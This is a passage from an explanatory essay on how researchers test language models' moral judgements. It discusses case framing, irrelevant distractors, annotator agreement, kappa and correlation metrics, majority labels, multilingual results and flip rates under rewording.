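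It is also debatable whether ignoring a changed norm is a success. In the original stories, an action counts as moral or immoral relative to the norm, so reversing the norm should arguably reverse the verdict, but Fitzgerald kept the old labels. One person made these choices, and some categories are tiny, so the exact percentages matter less than the large gap between the results for edits to names and edits to facts.

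### Exceptions to a simple rule

The candy cigarettes are an exception to the norm against pressuring people to smoke. Awad and colleagues' study of queues suggests that a designer would find it hard to list such exceptions in advance, even for a rule as simple as "no cutting in line". They wrote 25 scenarios, with 12 set in a deli, 7 outside a bathroom and 6 at airport security. Each participant saw the scenarios for one place. The people who wanted to cut in included someone about to vomit, someone holding a crying baby, and travellers whose flights left in 20 minutes or in three hours.

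Participants said yes or no to each request and rated its effects from −50 (a lot worse off) to 50 (a lot better off), including the effects if everyone in the same situation cut in. Half gave these ratings before their judgements and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suspect that people make such estimates anyway when they judge.

The share of participants who said yes varied by degrees across the scenarios. If participants had applied the rule strictly, almost everyone would have said no every time. If they had applied it with one exception, for people who don't want what the line is for, the scenarios would have split into one group with nearly all yes answers and one with nearly all no answers. That exception would also send a diabetic who urgently needs sugar to the back of the deli line, because he, like everyone else in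 it, wants to buy something. The exception is also hard to apply. Awad and colleagues treated the deli line as a line for buying things, but they concede that someone could see it as a line for getting anything at all from the cashier, in which case the customer who needs a clean spoon would have to wait.

All the ratings were related to the judgements, most strongly those for the question about everyone cutting in. This suggests that a program should estimate a few quantities for each new case, as Awad and colleagues' model does, instead of looking up the person's reason in a list. A list of 25 reasons doesn't cover a 26th, but a program could still estimate how long someone with that reason would hold up the line.

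Such a program still needs the right facts. A customer who has dropped a spoon and wants to cut in line for a quick word with the cashier can be described in two ways. The line would hardly slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon could cut in, but it could stop moving if everyone who wanted a quick word with the cashier could. The question "what if everyone in this situation did that?" has no definite answer until somebody chooses between the two descriptions.

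### Facts picked out in advance

In most tests of moral judgement, whoever wrote the case has already made that choice. In the extended version of *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues describe how this happens. Writers keep the details with obvious moral importance and leave out eye-catching but morally irrelevant ones, such as the weather or a brand name. They use loaded verbs like "steal" and "save", and often end with a question that signals a dilemma. Readers also assume that a storyteller mentions things for a reason, so they expect every remaining detail to matter. The one-sentence version of the switch case similarly includes the fact that the trolley kills Jack but leaves out what he was wearing.

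Only one of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey gave a model a raw stream of information from which it had to extract the morally relevant details. They compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but an AI agent at work will not receive a short, tidy summary of its situation. Snoswell and colleagues want tests that use what such an agent would have, such as long recordings that aren't cropped around the key moment, or logs of the agent's own reasoning and actions. The model would have to notice for itself that something moral was at stake. These tests would be more realistic but harder to mark, because someone would still have to go through each recording and decide what mattered.

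### How a ranking changed

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much the usual way of presenting moral cases helps language models. They tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. For each case, a model had to complete the five steps into which the researchers divide moral competence, from listing the relevant features to identifying what further information would be useful. Twenty-two non-experts did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Several hundred assessors then compared answers in pairs.

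The researchers used these comparisons to score each system, applying the same formula that Kim and colleagues used to turn a difference in value into a probability of swerving. The researchers set the non-experts' score at 0, so a model that scored 0.33 would win about 58% of its comparisons with the non-experts.

The first experiment used 12 published cases, three of them from *Moral Stories*. For the second, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant information. They also recruited professional philosophers and used answers from nine of them. The table gives the results for identifying the relevant features, with scores converted into the chance of beating the non-experts.

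| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Four models beat the non-experts on the published cases and none did worse, but on the new cases none beat them and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also fell behind at weighing the features. No model differed clearly from the non-experts in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion on the new cases, so the models seem to have difficulty noticing what matters and judging how much it matters.

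The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any of the tasks. They may have no special skill at them, or the assessors may not have recognised it. On average, 72% to 73% of the assessors in each comparison sided with the majority, though random choices would still have produced a little over 60%.

The experiments cannot show that the irrelevant details caused the reversal, because the new cases also lacked loaded language and could not have been in the models' training data, whereas the published ones may well have been. Kilov and colleagues also used GPT-4o to edit the new cases, which might have helped it answer them. They warn that differences in style between human and machine answers may have swayed the assessors.

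### Newer models and irrelevant details

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, had more encouraging results. It tested eight contemporary models on 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in settings from personal relationships to society at large. Each model listed the relevant features of a case with and without added noise, which could be a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same.

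To measure this, the researchers converted each list into an embedding and calculated how similar the two were. Nobody had to decide which features were correct, so the test is easy to run on a large scale. However, a model that answered "harm, fairness and honesty" to every case would get a perfect score. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the clean cases. A measure of overall similarity may also miss the loss of one crucial item. If a model listed the deaths, the rescue and Jill's motive in both versions of the push case, but mentioned the use of Jack's body in only one, the two lists would still be very similar.

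The short emotional stories come from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which found that they could change verdicts considerably. A typical story describes a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, the unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by 30 percentage points on average. On situations from Delphi's training data, they raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would answer "wrong" by 48 points. Both models are small, but the stories also shifted the probabilities of the larger GPT-4.1 by at least 10 points on average in cases without a clear answer.

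These results are compatible, because the newer models may be steadier, or a model may list the same features after reading about a foul smell but give them different weights. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could ask the same models for both the features and a verdict.

### Whether an encoding can be complete

Ignoring distractions does not help a program that lacks a relevant fact. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that any program with limited resources must leave something out. They define the breadth b of a representation as the number of people, groups or other things that it treats separately, plus the number of connections between them. Its depth H is how many steps ahead the program traces the consequences of an act. In their simplest model, the two must fit within a budget B:

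αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B,

where α, β and p are constants. If all three equal 1 and the budget is 60, a program with a breadth of 10 can look five steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look only two steps ahead, and with 30 only one.

They illustrate the problem with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects the two camps. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Sanctioning all three seems better over two steps, but sparing the connector is better over ten because sanctions breed lasting resentment. A short-sighted program therefore chooses wrongly. A far-sighted program also chooses wrongly if its encoding puts the connector and the extremists in a single group, because it must then treat all three alike and cannot consider sanctioning only the extremists. Guarini's vocabulary similarly groups both of Jill's acts under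 "kills".

Kanwal and colleagues call the resulting loss moral regret, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the action chosen. In the example it is about 0.32 on their scale. Nobody can calculate it for a real case, because that would require a description of everything relevant and an agreed measure of value. The theory also assumes that a finite list of morally relevant things exists and that programs merely lack the resources to use all of it. A particularist would dispute that assumption, so the theory does not settle whether a complete encoding is possible in principle.

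An encoding can still be good enough for a narrow task. MedEthEx's three duties cover a range of ordinary refusals of treatment, but they provide no way to record that a refusal would harm other people. If a patient with a dangerous contagious disease made a fully autonomous decision to refuse an antibiotic, MedEthEx would recommend accepting it, because its rule accepts every fully autonomous refusal.

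### Asking for the missing facts

A program that reads text has no fixed list of features, but every text leaves something out. The program could ask about what is missing, choosing its questions by checking whether the possible answers to each would lead to different verdicts. If the text states only that Jill diverted a trolley onto Jack, the program should ask whether anyone was on the other track, because the answer could reverse the verdict, but it has no need to ask what colour the trolley was.

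Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. The clearest example is ClarifyDelphi, a system trained to ask questions about a situation before Delphi judges it. Fitzgerald recommends the same approach after seeing how much changing a few words can matter. General language models also seem able to identify missing information. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, assessors thought four of the six models did this better than the non-experts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash kept this advantage on the new cases. However, nobody answered the models' questions, so the experiment cannot show whether answers would have improved their judgements.

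Asking for missing facts helps only if the program can use the answers. MedEthEx would have nowhere to record that a patient's disease was contagious, whereas a language model can add this to the text of the case. The program must also identify a fact as possibly relevant before it can ask about it, and the person who answers may have reasons to leave things out. An AI agent might be able to look for the facts itself, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it would then have to judge which ones are worth the effort of finding.

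## Comparing machine verdicts with human judgements

Even when a program has all the facts it needs, its testers must decide whose judgements to compare its verdicts with. Most of Hauser and colleagues' respondents accepted Ned using a man's body to slow a train. A program that forbids this act would score badly against those respondents, but well against a panel of philosophers who believe in the doctrine of double effect.

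### Choosing the judges

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. that a kidney was available. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive it. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Although he was an expert, his choice that night would make a poor label for a training case.

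Experts do better with more time, which is one reason hospitals have ethics committees. Experts also know facts that the public doesn't, such as how long a transplant is likely to last. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that committee members rarely have time to read everything, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and can fall into groupthink. Training in ethics doesn't protect people from irrelevant influences either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

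One argument for asking the public is political. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that people who pay for public hospitals have some right to see their values represented there, and that their moral concerns may be valid even where experts don't share them. Another argument, from Baderin's *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (2017), is that the public's judgements about cases are better evidence than philosophers' because prior commitment to a principle has not tainted them. A philosopher who has spent twenty years defending the doctrine of double effect may reject pushing Jack because she already accepts the doctrine. If so, her verdict is poor evidence for the doctrine, and a program that reaches the same verdict has matched her theory rather than an independent judgement about the case.

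The public can also be ignorant, confused or prejudiced, so a third option is to ask what people would say if they weren't. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study in support of his claim, and they want a program to predict such judgements about who should get a kidney.

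The researchers begin by asking people which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In their early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency and time on the waiting list should count, and that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. The researchers then show participants pairs of patients, setting the accepted features against one another, and participants choose a patient or flip a coin. From these choices, a learning program estimates how each person weighs the features.

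The next step is to correct the human judgements. To reduce bias, the researchers leave out features, such as race, that people say should not count, and check whether other features, such as postal code, act as proxies for them. To measure ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change. To detect confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features. A participant who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine may be confused.

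She may also have judged correctly. If Dancy is right, a feature's weight can change when other features are added. A program that treated every such change as confusion would then remove the judgements that particularists care about most. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that confusion and dependence on context are hard to tell apart.

Corrected judgements are also hard to use as a test, because nobody has made them. A researcher can check a prediction about what better-informed people would say by informing some people and asking them, but cannot remove people's prejudices in the same way. The proposal therefore works best where ignorance is the main problem.

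### Rawls's procedure and reflective equilibrium

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls required a competent judge to have at least normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, try to allow for her own prejudices, and be able to imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He did not require her to hold any particular moral principle, because he wanted to test principles against competent judges' verdicts. The test would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

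He also restricted which of a competent judge's verdicts count. A considered judgement has to meet seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for giving it.
- She does not stand to gain from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one.
- She has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
- She feels certain.
- Other competent judges, at other times and places, decide similar cases the same way.
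- She has not reached it by consciously applying an ethical theory.

Few tests of machine judgement use verdicts that meet these conditions. The switch and push cases fail the third condition because they are hypothetical. The push case probably fails the sixth as well, since most respondents in Hauser and colleagues' study rejected pushing but about half of those in Awad and colleagues' study accepted it. Quarrels that people post online are real, but readers usually get only one side.

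Rawls then looked for principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. The principles had to be few, and simple enough to put into ordinary language. A neural network that matched every considered judgement would not meet this requirement, because nobody could apply its millions of weights. Matching the judgements was only his first test of a principle. People should also come to accept it through open discussion, use it to settle cases that had puzzled them, and sometimes conclude from it that one of their own judgements was mistaken.

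That last test became central to what Rawls later called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements until they fit. Suppose someone believes we should always save the greater number, accepts diverting the trolley and rejects pushing Jack. She has to give up either the principle or her verdict on pushing. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles and arguments from outside ethics. For example, Peter Singer argues that we recoil from pushing because our ancestors evolved to react emotionally to violence at close quarters, and that this has no moral importance. If she finds this convincing, she may decide her first verdict was a mistake.

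A label collected in a few minutes from an annotator (a person paid or recruited to judge cases) records that person's initial judgement. Some annotators would change their labels if they thought for longer, but a program trained on the original labels would keep giving the old answers.

### What a match can show

If a group of human judges is usually right, a program that matches their verdicts on new cases is probably usually right too. The value of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how reliable the judges are. An agreement score also cannot show that a program gives better verdicts than the judges, because it counts every disagreement with them as an error. If the judges overlook an injustice, a program's correct verdict lowers its score as much as a mistaken verdict would on another case.

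Critics of reflective equilibrium doubt that moral judgements deserve even this much trust. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief gives us no reason to think it credible, and that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be fiction. Defenders reply that the credibility comes from the process, in which people test their judgements against every relevant argument they can find. This reply gives little support to the verdicts of a program that has only copied people's first answers, since neither the program nor those people went through the process.

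Comparing a machine's verdict with a person's can be useful even if it doesn't settle who is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't assume that ideal judges would always be correct. They imagine a surgeon who picks a patient and then consults a program trained on choices he made in hundreds of calmer moments. He can be more confident if the program's choice matches his, and he has a reason to stop and think if it doesn't.

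### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can make a program look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people call 80 of 100 acts permissible and 20 wrong. Program A outputs "permissible" every time and agrees with them on 80 cases. Program B also agrees on 80, but these are 70 of the permissible acts and 10 of the wrong ones.

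Cohen's kappa separates the two programs by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both judges gave out their verdicts at random but kept the same proportions. For program A, chance agreement is

pₑ = (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8,

so κ is 0. Program B outputs "permissible" 80 times and "wrong" 20 times, just as people do. Its chance agreement is

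pₑ = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68,

and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

When the verdicts are ratings, researchers often use correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. The formula for ratings x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Correlation does not measure whether two sets of ratings are equal. Suppose people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and a program rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is 1, although every one of the program's ratings differs from the human rating, by 1.5 points on average.

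### What a majority label hides

Most tests reduce several people's answers to one label. With three annotators, a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote produce the same label, so the test does not distinguish cases the annotators agreed on from cases they disputed.

The label on a disputed case also depends heavily on who happened to be asked. Suppose 60% of a population thinks an act is wrong. Three people chosen at random will produce the majority label "wrong" with probability

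0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Suppose 60% of people think an act is wrong, and a test labels it by the majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators. About 35% of such panels would label the act "not wrong", and a program that correctly predicted the population's majority view would then be marked wrong. If 95% of people thought the act wrong, fewer than 1% of panels would give it the opposite label. Some of a program's errors on disputed cases are therefore due to chance in which annotators were chosen.

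A larger panel reduces this kind of error but still throws away the minority's answers. If the same group is outvoted every time, for instance because its members care more about loyalty, a program can score 100% without ever matching the group's verdicts where they differ from the majority's.

### The models and the majority

Machidon and colleagues drew the 500 items in their test of general language models equally from the five parts of ETHICS. They dropped items that a reader could settle by spotting a telling word or knowing a fact. The five parts ask different questions:

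- Commonsense: is this act morally wrong?
- Deontology: is this a reasonable excuse for not doing something?
- Justice: is this expectation or treatment reasonable?
- Utilitarianism: which of two options is better?
- Virtue: does this person show a particular trait?

Three annotators, from a pool of five, judged each item. The table gives each model's agreement with the majority.

| Model | All | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
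|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 82.0% | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 94.0% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9% | 92.0% | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| GaMS 27B | 80.0% | 88.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| GaMS 12B | 79.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
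| Gemma 12B | 78.5% | 91.0% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 50.5% | 88.0% |

The top three models, all large commercial systems, differed by only about three items out of 500. The other four were smaller models that anyone can download. The overall scores also don't show how much performance varied by type of item. Gemma 12B did as well as Claude on commonsense items but no better than guessing on utilitarian ones.

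Machidon and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed on 88.1% of items on average. The models' scores measure agreement with the majority of annotators, so comparing them with this figure does not show that the top models have caught up with people.

We can convert one into the other. When all three annotators agree, all three pairs agree. When they split 2–1, only one pair in three does. If u is the share of unanimous items and every item has three valid labels, then

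u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.881, so u ≈ 0.82.

On the unanimous 82% of items, every annotator matches the majority. On the other 18%, two out of three do. The average annotator therefore matches the majority on

0.82 + (0.18 × 2/3) ≈ 0.94,

or 94% of items, about five points more than the best model.

That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. A fairer comparison would be with a fourth person who judged the same items without a vote. Her score would depend on how the disagreement was spread across items. Suppose the annotators always agreed on some items and chose between two answers at random, with equal odds, on the rest. The random items would have to make up 23.8% of the test to produce the observed agreement. She would match the majority on half of those items, and so on 88.1% of the whole test. If instead every item were equally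 difficult, each annotator would give the more common answer about 93.6% of the time, and she would match the majority on about 92.6% of items.

If the annotators are interchangeable and judge independently, a fourth person would score between 88.1% and 92.6%, so the best models might be level with people or about four points behind.

### Two different levels of chance

The published kappas seem to tell a better story for the models. They are 0.849 to 0.857 for the top three models against the majority, but only 0.755 for the annotators among themselves. The human figure is a Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two judges. To see whether the two figures are comparable, we can rearrange the formula for kappa to find the chance agreement behind each:

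pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ).

| Comparison | Agreement | Published kappa | Implied chance agreement | Kappa with chance at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three models with the majority | 88.3–88.9% | 0.849–0.857 | About 22% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Annotators with one another | 88.1% | 0.755 | About 51% | About 0.76 |

The models' kappas are based on a chance agreement rate of only 22%, which is too low for a test with two possible answers to each question. Two judges who agree on 88% of such items must use the answers in similar proportions, which puts chance agreement at about 50% or higher. The rate may be too low because the calculation pooled the labels from all five parts of the test, so that "option A is better" counted as a possible random answer to a question about an excuse.

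If we assume 51% for both, the models' apparent lead almost disappears. But the corrected kappas still compare a majority with pairs, so we can't conclude that the models and the annotators are equally good.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked the annotators and the models why they judged an act wrong. Each could choose one or more of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers compared two sets of principles using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If an annotator chooses avoiding harm and keeping promises, and a model chooses avoiding harm and showing respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

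For excuses, judges also chose one main reason, such as that the excuse was irrelevant or morally wrong. For justice items, they chose a reason such as "deserved" or "not deserved". The researchers measured agreement on these reasons by counting how often two judges chose the same one.

| Rationale | Annotators with one another | Top models with one another | Annotators with models |
|---|---|---|---|
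| Commonsense principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason about an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason about justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can agree with people's verdicts for different reasons. Verdict agreement is almost 90%, and the figures are much lower both for people compared with models (last column) and for people compared with one another (first column). People who chose principles for the same commonsense item had an average overlap of only 0.420. Across the four rows, the overlap or agreement between people and models was 83% to 89% of the figure for people alone. The models did differ from people, but most of the apparent gap comes from how much people differ from one another.

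The reasons chosen are better evidence of a systematic difference between annotators and models. When annotators judged an excuse, their most common main reason was that it was irrelevant (38%), whereas the top models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In one item, somebody asks whether you are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the excuse for not paying is "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on the toll, but every model marked it morally wrong.

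The models also seldom chose promise-keeping for the deontology items, although it was the annotators' most common choice there (27%). For the commonsense items, the models and the annotators both chose harm most often, but the top models chose respect more often than the annotators did (26% against 18%).

These differences could matter in new cases. Suppose Jack secretly breaks a promise to Jill, who would never find out and would lose nothing by it. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself will object, but someone who objects only to harm may not. Until then, the two would have agreed about every broken promise that caused harm.

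The rationales don't show whether the models would actually give different verdicts in such a case, because a stated rationale need not be what produced the verdict. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the rationales only as reasons that the models express. The form may also explain some of the gap. When a model ticks "morally wrong" for the toll-booth excuse, the label may refer to the theft, while the annotators took the question to be about the excuse.

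Claude and Gemini, two of the best models, agreed with the majority to almost the same degree, but Gemini's choice of reasons was considerably further from the annotators' than Claude's. The top models also resembled one another more than people did, so asking several models may add less variety than asking several people.

In another item, someone claims to deserve good publicity from a customer after selling him a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the top models did not. Many readers would probably agree with the models. The annotators came from a broadly Central European background, and an answer scored as wrong because it differs from their majority view might match another group's.

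### A correlation of 0.95

In the best-known early comparison, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short moral scenarios from five psychology papers, after showing it 16 others as examples. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, and at more than 0.93 with the averages for each gender and age group that the researchers checked. They also looked for signs that the model had memorised the scenarios.

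The result surprised the researchers, who had doubted that language models could do this. It is less impressive than it sounds, because the scenarios covered such a wide moral range. Imagine that half of a set of scenarios describe good acts, with an average rating of 2.5, and half describe bad acts, with an average of −2.5. Within each half, the ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1. A program that knew only which acts were good and which were bad would have a correlation of

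r = 2.5 / √(2.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.93.

It would reach this figure even if it could not tell a rude remark from a murder. GPT-3.5 may have done better, but a single correlation across all the scenarios cannot show how much better. A separate correlation for the bad acts would be more informative.

Dillion and colleagues cautioned that their result was "just one anecdote". GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did and, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who cheered for the opposing team. They suggested that the model had difficulty where moral considerations conflict. They also warned that a language model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to turn many people's views into a single typical opinion.

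A later study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), compared how GPT-3.5, the newer GPT-4o and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts more favourably than people did and bad acts more harshly, and they used little of the rating scale.

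Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, challenged the 2023 result by changing the meaning of 30 of its scenarios with small changes in wording. The models' ratings then matched people's less well. But some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. It is hard to say what the right answer would be in such a case, so a mismatch there is weak evidence about moral judgement. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked people how confusing each scenario was and found that models matched human ratings better on the clearer ones.

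### Asking for the spread of opinion

The same 2026 study also tested whether models could predict disagreement. Earlier researchers had often asked a model the same question many times and treated its answers as if they came from different people, but the answers varied far less than real people's do. Dillion and colleagues instead asked models to estimate the distribution of people's answers, either by stating the share who would choose each rating or by giving an average and a standard deviation.

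They compared the predictions with ratings of 144 scenarios by 727 Americans, and with answers to 38 questions about family and gender roles from surveys in 32 countries. One of their measures was total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and divides by two:

d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If 60% of people call an act wrong and a model predicts 90%, the total variation distance between the two distributions is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The model would still get a perfect score on this case if it were tested only on whether it matches the majority label.

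Asking the models directly for the distribution worked better than repeating the question. The models could predict fairly well how much people would disagree, but their confidence in their own ratings was a poor guide to the accuracy of those ratings. Confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which cases to refer to a person, and predicted human disagreement may work better.

### Judgements in six languages

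A model's moral verdicts may match people's judgements in one language but not in another. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 freely downloadable models in six languages. Some of the cases were translated from English or Chinese. If English speakers labelled the cases, models may do best in English because the labels favour it, so the researchers also used UniMoral, a collection with separate labels from speakers of each language.

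They measured performance by weighted F1. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the model was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when it should have. Weighted F1 averages these scores, weighting each by how common the verdict is, and a perfect score is 1.

| Language | Weighted F1 against that language's own labels |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
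| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Neither translation nor the use of English-speaking annotators can explain these differences. On the Chinese cases, the models scored slightly higher in English than in Chinese, and highest in Russian, though their best score was only 0.51.

The figures may not measure how well the models know each community's morals. On a balanced set of cases with two possible answers, a program that always gave the same answer would have a weighted F1 of 0.33, about the score for Hindi, so some of the models may barely have been able to do the task in that language. Speakers of some languages may also have disagreed more with each other, which would make their majority labels harder to predict. All 13 models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may have a smaller gap.

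Farid and colleagues used a second language model to classify the explanations given by Qwen-3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. They also compared the models' verdicts with the values that people in each community had reported in a questionnaire, and found few connections. For example, how much people cared about preventing harm did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. So the models do not seem to have been adapting to local values when they gave different verdicts in different languages.

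### When people see the group's verdict

People change their minds when they learn what others think, but all these comparisons treat human judgements as fixed. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of 2,159 participants read two disputes, decided whether the writer was at fault, and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain the users on each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged each dispute again.

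Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it.

| What participants saw | Judgements weakened |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How the group had divided | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

The displays showed only numbers, with no arguments or new facts about the dispute. Among people who saw only how the group had divided, 27.3% of judgements weakened when most users disagreed with them, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. The displays also made some people more confident. Where confidence could still rise, it did so in 25.9% of judgements after participants saw the division, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

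This doesn't show that the new judgements were better. As Chen and colleagues point out, a confident group may share a mistake. Rawls wanted people to change their minds after open discussion, but these participants didn't discuss anything.

The experiment matters for how researchers collect labels. If annotators can see one another's votes, some will move towards the majority, and agreement will rise without anyone thinking further about the cases. A program's verdict could have a similar effect, though the experiment tested only the influence of other people's views. Annotators should therefore record their own verdicts before they see the program's. Otherwise, a high score may partly measure how well the program persuaded them.

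## Testing whether a verdict depends on the facts of the case

A program might agree with most people about the switch and push cases only because it has learned to associate the word "push" with wrongdoing. An agreement score cannot show this, so researchers also change a case and check whether the verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same if Jill "reroutes" the trolley instead of "diverting" it, but it should change if the five people have already left the track.

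A program has to pass both halves of this test, because either one is easy to pass alone. A program that outputs "permissible" for every case will keep its verdict when only the wording changes, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit will always respond to a change in an important fact. Fitzgerald's classifier got every case right after a change of names or genders, but only about half after a change of fact.

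### How often a model disagrees with itself

Researchers usually report a flip rate, the share of cases where the verdict differs before and after an edit. This figure means little on its own for language models, because their wording is normally generated partly at random and the verdict can change even when the text stays the same.

Suppose a model always gives the same verdict on 80 of 100 cases and picks between two verdicts at random on the other 20. If we give it the same 100 texts twice, about 10 verdicts will differ. If we correct a spelling mistake in every text before asking again, about 10 will still differ. A flip rate of 10% after an edit would then reflect only the model's inconsistency, while 25% would show that the edit had an effect.

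In general, if a model calls an act wrong with probability p before an edit and q after it, the chance of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the edit has no effect, q equals p and the chance that the verdict flips is 2p(1 − p). A model that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time will therefore flip 18% of the time through random variation alone.

### Everyday disputes in other words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured both kinds of disagreement on 2,939 disputes, posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways:

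- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather that day.
- Two retellings changed the narration, either to the third person or to a first person without the forum's slang.
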